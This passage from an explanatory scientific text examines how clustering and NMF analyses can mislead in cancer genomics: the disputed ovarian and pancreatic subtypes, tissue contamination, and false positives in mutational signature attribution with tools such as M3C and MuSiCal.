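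### Comparing the results with data that have no subtypes

Frigyesi and Höglund had suggested a way to check for structure before naming any subtypes. They shuffled the gene values within each sample, then compared how quickly the reconstruction error fell in the real and shuffled data as they added factors. It fell faster in the real data for leukaemia, lung cancer, the brain samples and a series of measurements over time. For 53 head and neck cancers, it fell at almost the same rate in both. Keeping only the most variable fifth of the genes did not help, so they excluded the dataset from the rest of their study.

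This test is easy to pass, which makes the head and neck result more striking. Genes in the same pathway rise and fall together even if the patients form no distinct groups, and shuffling removes this correlation along with any subtypes. In 2014 Șenbabaoğlu and colleagues showed that Monti's consensus clustering can find false structure in data with only one cluster, and proposed comparing real results with simulated data that have the same correlations between genes. John and colleagues developed this into a statistical test, M3C.

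M3C starts with a principal component analysis of the real data, which gives each patient a position along every direction of variation. It replaces these positions with random draws from bell curves that match the real data's spread in each direction, then converts the draws back into gene activity. The simulated patients have the real correlations between genes but form a single cluster. M3C creates 100 such datasets and runs Monti's consensus clustering on each.

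It measures instability as the share of patient pairs whose consensus lies between 0.1 and 0.9, meaning that they are clustered together in some runs but not others. The p-value for a given number of clusters is roughly the fraction of datasets simulated without subtypes that are at least as stable as the real one. A p-value of 0.27 means that about a quarter of these simulated datasets were at least as stable.

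John and colleagues also tested the older ways of choosing k, the number of clusters, on simulated data with one cluster. Monti's clustering became more stable on this instability measure as k increased, so it scored best at ten clusters, the most they tried. NMF's cophenetic coefficient was highest at two clusters. They then reanalysed seven published datasets.

| Data | Original method | Published number | Highest NMF coefficient | M3C |
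|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma | Monti | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Ovarian cancer | NMF | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Lung cancer | NMF | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Diffuse glioma | Monti | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Pheochromocytoma | Monti | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Breast cancer microRNA | NMF | 7 | not reported | 1 |
| Lupus | Hierarchical clustering | 7 | not reported | 1 |

The Cancer Genome Atlas had used NMF to find seven subtypes in the breast cancer data. John and colleagues found no significant evidence of even two, since the lowest p-value M3C gave for any number of clusters was 0.27. This does not show that the seven groups are meaningless, because M3C uses a different clustering algorithm and does not test the NMF groups themselves. Real subtypes also create correlations between genes, and the simulated data keep those correlations, which may make weak subtypes hard to detect. Still, anyone who wants to use the seven subtypes would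 need other evidence.

### What this means for the ovarian cancer dispute

M3C's results weaken part of the case against four ovarian subtypes. Way and colleagues reported that the coefficient was highest at two clusters in each cohort. If it also tends to be highest at two when there are no subtypes, that result is weak evidence about ovarian cancer. Their comparison between cohorts does not use the coefficient, so the bias does not affect it. The finding about the borderline tumours is also fairly safe, because a general bias towards two would not explain why removing 18 tumours changed the coefficient at three.

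M3C did not support two or three subtypes either. In the Atlas data, its lowest p-value was 0.0078, for five subtypes. One reason for caution is that this p-value depends on a curve that M3C fits to the results of 100 simulations. Counting those results directly cannot give a p-value below 1 in 101, or 0.0099. Another is that John and colleagues found a silhouette width of 0.27 for five subtypes and 0.30 for the original four. Silhouette width is higher when tumours lie closer to their own group than to the others.

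M3C also compares each number of clusters only with a single cluster. John and colleagues say that it does not formally test one number against another, and that groups it supports may not reappear in an independent dataset. Its result of five clusters and Way and colleagues' result of two or three do not necessarily conflict, because five clusters can be unusually stable among the Atlas patients without being the ones found in Japan or Australia.

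### Ovarian subtypes since 2018

*Consensus on Molecular Subtypes of High-Grade Serous Ovarian Carcinoma* (2018) compared three existing classifiers on published data. An earlier version, *Consensus on Molecular Subtypes of Ovarian Cancer*, reports 15 datasets containing 1,774 tumours. The study produced consensusOV, a classifier trained on tumours that all three older ones had placed in the same subtype. The City University of New York's public health school announced in *CUNY researcher helps define subtypes of ovarian cancer* (2018) that the study had resolved the controversy over how to define the subtypes.

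Training a classifier on the tumours that existing classifiers agree about makes it more reliable at recognising the four subtypes, but this approach assumes there are four. Many tumours are also not clear examples of any subtype. Medical Xpress' *Researcher helps define subtypes of ovarian cancer* (2018) reported that researchers were still trying to find out whether these tumours were mixtures of subtypes or did not fit the scheme at all. *A patient stratification signature mirrors the immunogenic potential* (2024) ran consensusOV six times on each dataset and left 13% of tumours unassigned because their top two subtypes scored too closely.

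In the most direct follow-up to Way and colleagues, *Molecular subtypes of high-grade serous ovarian cancer across racial groups* (2023), Davidson, Barnard and colleagues sequenced RNA from the tumours of new patients, 262 Black and 309 White women, and analysed these two cohorts alongside the four that had matched before. Clusters agreed better across the six cohorts when the tumours were divided into two or three clusters than into four. With three clusters, the highest correlation between clusters that were not supposed to match was 0.07. With four, every cohort's highest was between 0.17 and 0.34, so some supposedly different subtypes partly resembled each other. NMF and k-means agreed almost perfectly at two and three clusters, and less well at four.

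This is good evidence that the broad patterns exist across different populations and measuring technologies. The evidence about the number of subtypes is less independent than it looks, because the two studies share several authors, most of their method and four cohorts. The fourth subtype was again the least certain. When Davidson and colleagues assigned all tumours to the four standard subtypes, the differentiated subtype made up 7% of tumours in Black patients and 22–31% in the other cohorts.

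They also compared the subtypes using data other than gene expression. They stained tumour tissue for immune cells and found more of them in immunoreactive and mesenchymal tumours than in proliferative ones. This supports part of the biological description, though the same result could arise if there were three subtypes. Differences in survival were less consistent across cohorts. Compared with mesenchymal tumours, immunoreactive tumours had about half the risk of death in the Mayo and Australian cohorts (a hazard ratio of 0.54 in each), but no difference in the Atlas cohort (1.01).

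Other researchers have continued to find four subtypes. *Stroma-associated master regulators of molecular subtypes predict patient prognosis in ovarian cancer* (2015) reports four in the Atlas data, with both NMF and k-means, and four in each of two other cohorts. But for the other cohorts, the researchers used 749 genes they had selected for distinguishing the four subtypes in the Atlas. Selecting genes this way makes it easier to find the same four groups.

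*Comprehensive analysis of consensus molecular subtypes for ovarian cancer* (2024) also favours four subtypes, after running NMF on a merged collection of datasets. The study started with 1,987 samples, and 975 remained after the researchers removed tumours that represented their group poorly. Planey and Gevaert (2016), in *CoINcIDE*, point out that researchers must correct datasets for technical differences before merging them, and that this correction may also remove real differences between patients.

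Studies that use other kinds of data report different numbers of subtypes. *Multi‐omics‐based analysis of high grade serous ovarian cancer subtypes* (2023) combines gene expression with DNA changes and chemical marks on DNA, and reports seven. *Decoding the Genomic and Functional Landscape of Emerging Subtypes in Ovarian Cancer* (2025) uses patterns of chromosome damage and reports five, two of them in tumours that cannot repair DNA properly. For about 81% of patients, all of the patient's samples fell into the same cluster. These subtypes may not match the ones based on gene expression alone, so they do not show how many expression-based subtypes there are.

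In practice, four subtypes remain the standard. Collin and Doherty, in *Patterns of Associations with Epidemiologic Factors by High-Grade Serous Ovarian Cancer*, treat the four as established and compare their risk factors across 11 studies, using a 55-gene test. Doherty was also a senior author of both studies that found four to be too many. *Transcriptome signatures for the identification of bevacizumab responders in ovarian cancer* (2026) uses consensusOV to assign patients to the same four subtypes, in a search for patients who will benefit from the drug bevacizumab.

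## Can a factor replicate and still be misread?

A factor can replicate across groups of patients and still have the wrong name. Surgeons often remove some healthy tissue along with a tumour, and the amount varies from patient to patient. A factor for healthy tissue can therefore replicate wherever laboratories analyse whole tumour samples. Healthy tissue in the samples probably explains most of the evidence for two published subtypes of pancreatic cancer.

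The healthy pancreas consists largely of acinar cells, which make digestive enzymes. The most common pancreatic cancer, pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma, resembles the organ's ducts, and cancer cells often make up less than half of a tumour sample. In Moffitt, Marayati and colleagues' *Virtual microdissection identifies distinct tumor- and stroma-specific subtypes of pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* (2015), a pathologist estimated that supporting tissue, or stroma, made up 48% of the average primary tumour.

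### A subtype that kept coming back

In *Subtypes of Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma and Their Differing Responses to Therapy*, Collisson, Sadanandam and colleagues (2011) combined data from 27 of their own tumour samples with a published dataset and ran NMF with consensus clustering. They settled on three subtypes, naming one classical and another quasi-mesenchymal, because its active genes are typical of connective tissue. The third had high activity in genes for digestive enzymes, so they named it exocrine-like, after the part of the pancreas that releases those enzymes. They then chose 62 genes that distinguish the subtypes and reported the same three subtypes in three more published datasets.

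Bailey and colleagues described four subtypes in *Genomic analyses identify molecular subtypes of pancreatic cancer* (2016). One combined the gene activity of enzyme-making and hormone-making cells, and they named it aberrantly differentiated endocrine exocrine, or ADEX. According to Torre-Healy, Kawalerski and colleagues (2023), in *Open-source curation of a pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma gene expression analysis platform (pdacR)*, Bailey's team also used NMF with consensus clustering, this time on RNA sequencing data from 96 tumours. The Cancer Genome Atlas researchers later applied both schemes to 150 tumours and found that the ADEX tumours were a subset of the exocrine-like ones. *Genomic Heterogeneity of Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma and Its Clinical Impact* ranks this subtype as the third most frequently identified in the literature, under five different names.

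Some of these replications were weaker than they seem. Lautizi, Baumbach and colleagues (2022), in *The limits of molecular signatures for pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma subtyping*, point out that Collisson's team found its three subtypes when it clustered the additional datasets together with the original data. Clustering each additional dataset alone gave different groups. Janky and colleagues had more success with 118 patients in *Prognostic relevance of molecular subtypes and master regulators in pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma*. Their three groups matched Collisson's almost perfectly, but Janky's team used the 62 genes that Collisson's team had already selected to separate those groups. The exocrine-like patients did badly in Janky's study, whereas Collisson's team had linked that subtype to a good prognosis.

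### Evidence that the genes came from healthy cells

Collisson and colleagues looked for the subtypes in 19 human and 15 mouse pancreatic cancer cell lines, which contain no healthy pancreas, and found only the classical and quasi-mesenchymal ones. The absence of the exocrine-like subtype was a warning sign, and they considered whether that subtype came from normal tissue next to the tumour. They rejected this explanation because the subtype still appeared in their own 27 samples, which they had microdissected, cutting out the cancer cells to leave most other tissue behind.

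Growing cells in a dish can change their apparent subtype, so a subtype's absence from cell lines is not decisive. Moffitt and colleagues assigned all the cell lines they studied to a single subtype, even though the patients' tumours included two. Torre-Healy and colleagues compared cell lines with the tumours they were grown from. The exocrine-like and ADEX genes lost their activity in the cell lines, whether it had been high or low in the original tumour. Genes for the classical and quasi-mesenchymal subtypes stayed active.

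They also compared gene activity with purity, the share of a sample's cells that are cancerous. In 150 tumours from the Cancer Genome Atlas, the activity of the ADEX genes had a rank correlation of −0.260 with purity (p = 0.0014). In 309 tumours from another study, the activity of the exocrine-like genes had a correlation of −0.221 with a proxy for purity based on mutation frequencies (p = 0.0003). Both correlations are weak, since squaring them suggests that purity accounts for only about 7% and 5% of the variation in ranks. But purity is a crude measure of acinar contamination, because an impure sample can be full of scar tissue and contain no acinar cells.

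Some tumours had both high purity and highly active exocrine genes. Pathologists identified these as acinar cell carcinomas, a different and rarer cancer. Bailey and colleagues had included acinar cell carcinomas in their cohort, much as the Australian ovarian study had included borderline tumours. The enzyme genes were active in these patients' cancer cells themselves, but the patients did not have ductal adenocarcinoma.

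Acinar cells can dominate a sample's profile because they devote so much of their activity to making enzymes. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Impact of Molecular Subtyping of Pancreatic Cancer*, cite a finding by Puleo and colleagues that 39 genes can supply half of the RNA transcripts in normal acinar cells. Suppose acinar cells contribute 5% of the RNA in a sample. Those 39 genes would then supply at least 2.5% of the total, or about 0.064% each. With 20,000 genes in all, the average share is 0.005%, so each acinar gene would have about 13 times the average. If acinar cells contributed only 1% of the RNA, each would have less than three times the average.

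Across samples like these, 39 genes rise and fall together by a factor of five, which is the sort of pattern NMF picks out. Collisson and colleagues also kept only genes whose activity varied strongly between samples, which would have favoured the acinar genes. The same arithmetic weakens their argument from microdissection, because a small remnant of acinar tissue could produce the pattern. Maurer and colleagues later used a laser to separate cancer cells from stroma in 60 tumours. Zhou and colleagues report that most of the exocrine-like and ADEX genes were largely missing from the cancer-cell samples.

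### Using NMF to separate the tissues

Moffitt and colleagues also used NMF, but they deliberately included healthy tissue. They analysed 145 primary tumours, 61 metastases, 17 cell lines, 46 samples of normal pancreas and 88 normal samples from other organs. Some factors matched particular organs, such as the liver or lung. Two were specific to the pancreas, one with genes for hormones such as insulin and the other with genes for digestive enzymes. Another two described stroma. The last two described cancer cells, and the team named them classical and basal-like. They chose the name basal-like because similar tumours occur in the breast and bladder.

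Moffitt and colleagues called this approach virtual microdissection. Its advantage is that it treats each sample as a mixture. Suppose NMF gives two tumours 4 units each of a classical factor, but gives the first 5 units of an exocrine factor and the second only 1. Assigning each tumour to its largest factor would label the first exocrine-like and the second classical, although their cancer cells may be identical. They instead set aside the factors for normal tissue and grouped the tumours using only genes from the two cancer-cell factors, which would make both of these tumours classical.

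NMF did not label the factors by tissue. Jen Jen Yeh, one of the researchers, told The Pathologist that the method "forced us to understand at the back end" what the factors meant. The team had several independent ways to find out. A pathologist estimated how much tumour, stroma and normal tissue each sample contained. In liver samples, the amount of a tumour factor rose with the share of cancer cells, while the amount of the liver factor fell.

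In another check, the researchers used 37 human tumours they had grown in mice. The cancer cells in these tumours are human but the stroma comes from the mouse, so the RNA sequence shows which tissue produced it. RNA from the genes in the cancer-cell factors was human, and RNA from the genes in the stromal factors was mouse.

The team then looked for Collisson's genes among those with the largest weights in its own factors.

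| Collisson's subtype | Matches in Moffitt's factors |
|---|---|
| Exocrine-like | 17 of 17 genes in the normal exocrine factor |
| Classical | 20 of 22 genes in the classical tumour factor |
| Quasi-mesenchymal | 6 of 20 genes in the basal-like tumour factor and 6 of 20 in the stromal factors |

The team could not distinguish gene activity in the exocrine-like cluster of tumours from that in adjacent normal tissue. The tumours grown in mice rarely expressed the exocrine-like genes. They expressed the quasi-mesenchymal genes partly as human and partly as mouse RNA, so that subtype seems to reflect both a real difference between cancers and a difference in stroma.

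### Is there still a case for an exocrine subtype?

Zhou and colleagues, including Bailey, argued in 2021 that it was too early to discard the exocrine-like and ADEX subtypes. They pointed out that some cell lines and tumours grown in mice kept an exocrine-like profile, which contamination with healthy human tissue would not easily explain. They also objected that most pancreatic tumours contain few cancer cells, so studying only pure samples leaves out most patients.

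The cell lines are better evidence, because they suggest that some cancers have exocrine-like gene activity. But a few such cancers could share a cluster with many contaminated samples. Zhou and colleagues also describe work by Noll and colleagues, who sorted tumours by staining them for two proteins, HNF1A and KRT81. Patients in the group they called exocrine-like survived longest, and their tumours resisted several drugs. Neither protein is a digestive enzyme, so this group could be real but different from the one that NMF found.

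Wnuk, Skowron and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular Subtypes of Pancreatic Cancer*, conclude that the exocrine-like and ADEX subtypes probably reflect contamination, and that most tumours belong to a classical or a basal-like lineage. Collisson and Bailey had themselves co-written a 2019 review that sorted the subtypes into two main lineages. Torre-Healy and colleagues also favour two, but they include Moffitt and Yeh, who were assessing their own scheme. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a more independent source, found that the exocrine-like and ADEX subtypes were associated with low tumour purity, and that the purer tumours formed two groups.

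The two remaining subtypes have problems too. Chan-Seng-Yue and colleagues sequenced single cells from 15 tumours and found both classical and basal-like cells in 13 of the tumours. Lautizi and colleagues tested four published sets of subtype genes in nine datasets and found that random sets of genes classified tumours about as well.

Healthy tissue can also resemble the remaining subtypes. *Transcriptomic Analyses of Normal Human Pancreata Reveal the Presence of Cancer Subtypes* reports that 29% of normal acinar samples had reduced exocrine activity and increased activity in classical and basal-like genes. The researchers found none of the KRAS mutations typical of pancreatic cancer in the samples at the position they tested. Activity in these genes therefore does not prove that the RNA came from cancer cells.

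### Normal brain and stressed cells

Glioblastoma, the most common primary malignant brain cancer in adults, has a similar history. The Cancer Genome Atlas divided it into proneural, neural, classical and mesenchymal subtypes by clustering, not factorization. *A reference collection of patient-derived cell line and xenograft models* (Stringer, Day and colleagues, 2019) describes a later suggestion that neural samples are mostly normal brain with a small percentage of tumour cells. This could explain why the neural subtype has no characteristic mutations.

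Their own samples fit this explanation. Four of the 12 tumour specimens had significant activity in neural genes, and under the microscope the neighbouring tissue contained both tumour and normal brain. They also found another reason for caution about cell lines, since five of the 12 lines had a different subtype in the dish from the original tumour but matched it again when grown in mice.

A test for whether clusters exist might not catch this error, because samples containing a lot of normal brain can form a stable cluster. One such test, John and colleagues' M3C, supported four clusters in glioblastoma.

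Laboratory handling can create a misleading pattern even when every cell comes from the right tissue. To sequence cells one at a time, researchers usually break tissue apart with enzymes, often at body temperature. In 2017 van den Brink and colleagues reported that this step had switched on stress genes, including *Fos* and *Jun*, in some muscle stem cells, making them look like a separate subpopulation.

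NMF applied to such data could return the stress response as a gene programme in every laboratory that uses a similar protocol. But *Fos* and *Jun* also respond to injury and growth signals in living tissue, so deleting every programme that contains them would remove some real biology. A better check is to look for the programme in nuclei from immediately frozen tissue, which researchers can sequence without the warm enzyme treatment. If the programme is missing there but grows stronger in other samples as the enzyme treatment gets longer, the handling probably caused it.

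### Measuring the suspected cause

Refitting the model to new samples cannot settle these disputes if the new samples have the same contamination or were handled the same way. Researchers need to measure the suspected cause separately and compare it with the amount of the factor in each sample. For pancreatic tumours, this means counting acinar cells under a microscope, and for glioblastoma, it means estimating how much normal brain each sample contains. Brain-imaging researchers can record head motion and compare it with their fMRI components.

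A factor can correlate with a suspected cause that didn't produce it. For example, an aggressive tumour might destroy the acinar tissue around it, so a factor for aggressiveness would be low wherever acinar cells were plentiful, even if every gene in it came from the cancer. With the tumours grown in mice, researchers can rule this out because they can tell which cells made the RNA. Where that is impossible, they can sometimes change the suspected cause and see whether the factor changes too, such as by adding a known amount of normal pancreas RNA to a pure tumour sample.

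## Why did mutational signatures give false positives, and what corrected them?

Researchers use mutational signatures to work out what damaged a tumour's DNA. Signature 3 often appears in cancers that have lost both copies of BRCA1 or BRCA2, genes that cells need to repair broken DNA accurately. *Mutational signatures in hematological malignancies* (Sartori, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) reports that in breast cancer, signatures of this repair defect are closely associated with a response to PARP inhibitors, a class of cancer drugs. A false report of Signature 3 could therefore lead a doctor to choose the wrong drug.

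### Extracting signatures and fitting known ones

The usual table of mutation counts has a row for each of the 96 types described earlier, which combine six substitutions with the neighbouring base on each side. Four bases allow 12 substitutions, but bases pair across the two strands of DNA, so a change from cytosine to thymine on one strand is also a change from guanine to adenine on the other. Researchers count each such pair once, which leaves six.

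Researchers analyse this table in two ways. *Extraction* uses NMF to estimate both the signatures (W) and the number of mutations each contributed to each tumour (H) from the counts alone. This can reveal new signatures, but researchers usually do it with at least several hundred tumours. *Fitting* takes W from a list of known signatures and estimates only H, so it works even for a single patient. The standard list is COSMIC, the Catalogue of Somatic Mutations in Cancer, which grew from 30 signatures in version 2 to 79 in version 3.3. Newer versions write Signature 3 as SBS3, where SBS stands for single-base substitution.

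Adding a signature to a fit can lower the error but never raise it. Without a limit on the number of signatures, a fit therefore tends to assign a few mutations each to many signatures that are absent from the tumour. This is called over-assignment.

### The repair defect in multiple myeloma

Multiple myeloma is a cancer of the antibody-producing cells in bone marrow. An earlier study fitted the COSMIC list to myeloma genomes and proposed that a significant fraction of patients had Signature 3. *A practical guide for mutational signature analysis in hematological malignancies* (Maura, Degasperi and colleagues, 2019) examined this claim in 30 patients.

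They first extracted signatures with two NMF programs, and both found five. One of the five merged Signatures 1 and 5, which accumulate with age. The others were Signature 2 (caused by a family of DNA-editing enzymes called APOBEC), Signature 8, Signature 9, and a new signature they named MM1. Neither program found Signature 3.

They then fitted all 30 COSMIC signatures to the same tumours with a program called deconstructSigs. Signature 3 now appeared. So did Signature 4, which comes from tobacco smoke, and Signature 16, which is specific to the liver, although neither is plausible in myeloma. The program's rule of discarding any signature that accounts for less than 6% of a tumour's mutations did not remove them. A second program, which had no such rule, attributed small shares of every patient's mutations to unlikely sources such as ultraviolet light. Neither program could find MM1, because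 it was not one of the 30 signatures.

Maura and colleagues next checked whether they needed Signature 3 to explain the data. Including it lowered the error by a statistically significant amount, as an extra signature usually does, but the fit was about as good without it. When they left it out, most of the mutations assigned to it were assigned to Signatures 5 and 8 instead. The fit became clearly worse when they used Signature 3 in place of either of those.

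They also looked for other traces of the repair defect using HRDetect, a classifier that estimates whether a tumour has the defect from six measurements, including the numbers of certain small deletions and larger rearrangements. Without Signature 3, it classified none of the 30 tumours as having the defect. With Signatures 3 and 8 included, it flagged one, but that tumour lacked the deletions and rearrangements typical of the defect.

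HRDetect is only partly independent of the disputed result because Signature 3 is one of its six measurements. The deletions and rearrangements are better evidence because the fit used substitutions, which are a different kind of mutation. Both were much rarer in the myelomas than in breast cancers with BRCA mutations. Maura and colleagues concluded that Signature 3 was probably a false positive in these patients, though they said a larger group might include some real cases.

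### Flat signatures

Signature 3 (SBS3) is easy to assign by mistake because it is *flat*, meaning that it contains nearly all of the 96 mutation types in fairly similar proportions. *Unravelling the instability of mutational signatures extraction via archetypal analysis* (Pancotti, Rollo and colleagues, 2023) measured flatness as each signature's cosine similarity to a profile that gives every type equal weight. Cosine similarity is 1 if two profiles have identical proportions and 0 if they share no mutation types. SBS3 scored 0.87, the highest in the catalogue, and SBS1 scored 0.15, the lowest. A signature spread evenly over 73 types would score about 0.87, and one spread evenly over two types would score about 0.14.

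Flat signatures, alone or in combination, can be mistaken for one another. Suppose there were only four mutation types. Signature A produces them in the proportions (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), signature B in the proportions (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), and signature C in equal proportions. A tumour with 500 mutations from A and 500 from B should have about 250 of each type, as should a tumour with 1,000 mutations from C. If C indicated a repair defect, it would be impossible to tell from the counts whether the patient had the defect. Real signatures rarely match a mixture exactly, but chance variation in the counts can hide the difference.

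Jiang, Wu and Rozen (2025), in *Benchmarking 13 tools for mutational signature attribution*, counted how many combinations of signatures fit each tumour's mutations acceptably well. They tested all 1,048,575 combinations of the 20 signatures already reported in stomach cancer on each of 75 stomach tumours. They counted a combination as acceptable if its cosine similarity to the tumour's mutation counts was above 0.969, the median for published results. The median tumour had 11,189 acceptable combinations. When they also required each signature to supply at least 3% of the mutations, an average of 447 combinations per tumour still passed, although 11 tumours had none.

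Choosing the best-fitting combination of signatures does not solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues also simulated 100 stomach tumours with known signatures. In 99 of them, a wrong combination fitted better than the true one, because extra signatures can fit chance variation in the mutation counts. With the 3% rule, the best-fitting combination was correct for only 13 tumours.

In an extreme example from *Accurate and sensitive mutational signature analysis with MuSiCal* (2024), Jin, Gulhan and colleagues simulated a tumour with seven signatures and fitted the COSMIC list to it by nonnegative least squares, which finds the closest fit that uses no negative amounts. The fit included all seven true signatures and 18 false ones. No minimum-percentage cutoff removed all the false signatures while keeping all the true ones. A signature concentrated in a few mutation types can be convincing with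 few mutations, while one spread evenly across types may be doubtful even with many.

Their program, MuSiCal, instead calculates how much less probable the observed counts would be without a given signature, and keeps the signature only if the drop in probability exceeds a threshold. With a suitable threshold, it recovered exactly the seven true signatures.

### Signatures that bleed between patients

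Extraction also produces its own kind of false positive. If only some of the tumours in an analysis have a signature, NMF may assign small amounts of it to the others. Maura and colleagues call this *bleeding*.

Maura and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 52 cases of acute myeloid leukaemia. Two patients had developed leukaemia after platinum chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, and the other 50 had received no treatment before their samples were taken. Extraction found a signature of platinum damage, which accounted for more than 30% of the mutations in the two treated patients. It also wrongly assigned some of this signature to untreated patients. When the researchers removed the two treated patients and repeated the extraction, the platinum signature disappeared.

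The same error occurred in chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, which has two forms. In one, the cancer cells have passed through the germinal centres of the lymph nodes, where an enzyme leaves Signature 9 in their DNA. In the other, they have not, but extraction still assigned some Signature 9 to those patients. Maura and colleagues removed this error both by extracting signatures from each form separately and by refitting all the tumours using only the signatures that extraction had found, discarding small contributions.

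Their general advice was to extract signatures first, match them to the catalogue, and then fit only the matched signatures. For the myelomas, this removed most of the false positives and kept MM1. Sartori and colleagues still recommended the procedure in 2026. It is of limited use for blood cancers, because extraction needs many patients and many mutations, and many blood cancers are rare and have few mutations.

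### How the penalty changes the signatures

Extraction can also distort a signature before anyone tries to match it. Flat signatures are most vulnerable because they are positive wherever other signatures are, so NMF can subtract some of another signature from them without changing the fit.

Jin and colleagues simulated tumours from SBS3, SBS8, SBS12 and SBS23. Ordinary NMF recovered SBS8, SBS12 and SBS23 accurately, but its version of SBS3 had too little weight on the mutation types common in the other three. When they matched this distorted signature to the catalogue, they got a mixture that included SBS39, which they had not simulated.

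MuSiCal tries to prevent this with a minimum-volume penalty. It chooses nonnegative W and H to minimise:

D(X | WH) + λ log det(WᵀW + δI)

D measures the mismatch between the observed counts, X, and the reconstruction, WH. The second term is the penalty, which favours signatures that lie close together around the data. I is the identity matrix, and δ, which MuSiCal sets to 1, stops the logarithm from falling to minus infinity. MuSiCal tries a range of values for λ, the strength of the penalty, and keeps the largest one that does not make the fit significantly worse than it would be with almost no penalty.

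In simulations based on different tumour types, adding a minimum-volume penalty reduced the average error in the signatures by 67–98% compared with ordinary NMF. But the penalty works best when many samples are close to pure, and the simulations provided such data because most of the tumours got nearly all their mutations from a few signatures. Jin and colleagues chose this setting to match estimates from real tumours, but those estimates came from an earlier signature analysis and may share its errors.

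SparseSignatures, which Lal, Liu and colleagues (2021) presented in *De novo mutational signature discovery in tumor genomes using SparseSignatures*, has a penalty that favours zeros. It minimises:

‖M − (α₀β₀ + αβ)‖² + λ‖β‖₁

Here M is the table of counts, with tumours in the rows. The new signatures are in β, and α gives the number of mutations from each. The penalty is λ times the sum of the entries in β, which pushes small entries towards zero. The penalty could distort a truly flat signature, so the program keeps one flat background signature, β₀, fixed and unpenalised. This background is based on SBS5, which occurs in every type of cancer in COSMIC and in normal tissue. To choose λ and the number of signatures, the program hides 1% of the entries in M and finds the settings that predict them best.

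In Lal and colleagues' main simulation, SparseSignatures was more accurate than three other programs. Without the fixed background it did worse on every measure, so its success depends on the background being right. Lal and colleagues warn that it may be less accurate for little-studied populations.

They also ran all four programs on the same 560 breast cancers.

| Program | Signatures found | Entries close to zero | Found a signature like SBS3? |
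|---|---|---|---|
| SparseSignatures | 8, including the background | 15% | Yes |
| SigProfiler | 12 | 6% | No |
| SignatureAnalyzer | 12 | 45% | Yes |
| signeR | 7 | 12% | Yes |

The choice of program could therefore determine whether SBS3 appeared at all, both because of the penalty and because the programs choose the number of signatures differently. SignatureAnalyzer's results included a very sparse signature that matched nothing in COSMIC and no known cause of mutation, and Lal and colleagues considered it a likely artefact.

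SigProfiler missed SBS3 in an extraction from 560 breast cancers, although 36 had BRCA1 mutations and 39 had BRCA2 mutations, so the signature should have been present. Its absence from an extraction of 30 myelomas is therefore weak evidence that the myelomas lacked it. The rearrangements and deletions were needed to support that conclusion.

### Simulating data from the final answer

Jin and colleagues devised a way to check a completed analysis without knowing the true signatures:

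1. Extract signatures from the real tumours.
2. Match them to the catalogue and decide how many mutations each known signature contributed to each tumour. This is the final answer.
3. Simulate new mutation counts from the final answer.
4. Extract signatures from the simulated counts, using exactly the same settings as before.
5. Compare the two sets of extracted signatures. If the final answer describes the real tumours well, they should be similar.

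The Pan-Cancer Analysis of Whole Genomes, a large international project, had assigned SBS1, SBS5, SBS30 and SBS40 to its glioblastomas. Signatures extracted from data simulated with that assignment had a strong SBS40 component, which the signatures from the real tumours did not have. The real tumours also showed strong evidence of SBS8, which the simulated ones lacked. Data simulated from MuSiCal's assignment, which had eight signatures and did not include SBS40, reproduced the original extraction more closely.

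The project had assigned SBS40, another flat signature, to nearly every type of cancer, while MuSiCal found it only in kidney and bladder cancers. The comparison was not quite fair to the project, because MuSiCal sets its thresholds to make the simulated and real extractions agree. But small insertions and deletions provide separate evidence for MuSiCal's result. SBS40 tends to occur with a pattern of deletions called ID5, and even with the project's own assignments, the two were strongly correlated only in kidney and bladder cancers.

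The check also suggested that both the project and MuSiCal had assigned too much SBS5. Jin and colleagues think the catalogue's version of SBS5 may be inaccurate or combine several processes.

This method detects wrong answers only when they are inconsistent with the data. In the example with four mutation types, data simulated from signature C would look just like data from an equal mixture of A and B, so either answer would pass.

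### Finding the cause of a signature

Signatures that keep reappearing when NMF is run repeatedly can still be wrong, though many researchers trust them. Pancotti and colleagues simulated tumours from 11 signatures, many of them similar, and ran SigProfilerExtractor, a newer version of SigProfiler. With 500 tumours, the signatures were almost identical from run to run, with an average stability score of 0.99 out of 1. But the program did not recover all 11 in any of the ten simulated datasets, because it consistently merged similar signatures. With 10,000 tumours, it recovered all 11 in eight of the ten datasets, even though the stability score dropped to 0.81. For comparison, the signatures in COSMIC version 3.3 come from 2,780 genomes.

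The catalogue labels 19 of the 79 signatures in version 3.3 as sequencing artefacts, which come from errors in reading the DNA. Pancotti and colleagues found that another 19 had neither an experimentally confirmed cause nor a statistical association with one.

Laboratory experiments can provide much stronger evidence about causes. In *A Compendium of Mutational Signatures of Environmental Agents*, Kucab, Zou and colleagues (2019) exposed human stem cells to 79 known or suspected carcinogens and sequenced 324 genomes. Forty-one of the agents produced a characteristic substitution signature. The review *Mutational spectra and mutational signatures* reports that, in these experiments, simulated sunlight closely reproduced Signature 7, the tobacco-smoke chemical benzo[a]pyrene reproduced Signature 4, and the plant toxin aristolochic acid reproduced Signature 22.

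Untreated control cells also acquired mutations. Their pattern resembled Signature 18, which researchers attribute to damage by reactive oxygen. Without these controls, every chemical would have appeared to cause Signature 18.

For defects inside the cell, researchers can disable a repair gene and see which mutations follow. As Koh, Zou and Nik-Zainal (2020) explain in *Mutational signatures*, researchers first grow the edited cells long enough for mutations to accumulate. Each cell then has its own mutations, so they isolate single cells, grow each into a colony and sequence several colonies. Finally, they subtract the mutations already present in the original cells and compare the rest with those in unedited controls.

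These experiments can also mislead. Koh and colleagues describe a colorectal cancer cell line without BRCA2 that many laboratories use to study the BRCA repair defect. The line also has a different repair defect, which produces so many mutations that it probably obscures the effect of losing BRCA2. A negative result in the carcinogen experiment is also hard to interpret, because the researchers treated the cells only once, for 2 to 24 hours, and some chemicals damage DNA only after liver enzymes convert them into another form.

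Several causes may also share a signature. Jin and colleagues point out that four tobacco chemicals produce substitutions resembling SBS4. Two of them, dibenz[a,h]anthracene and a substance the body makes from it, also cause a particular kind of small insertion. The other two, benzo[a]pyrene and the equivalent substance the body makes from it, do not. In this case, researchers can use the insertions to separate the two pairs, which they cannot do with the 96 substitution types.

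### How reliable are current programs?

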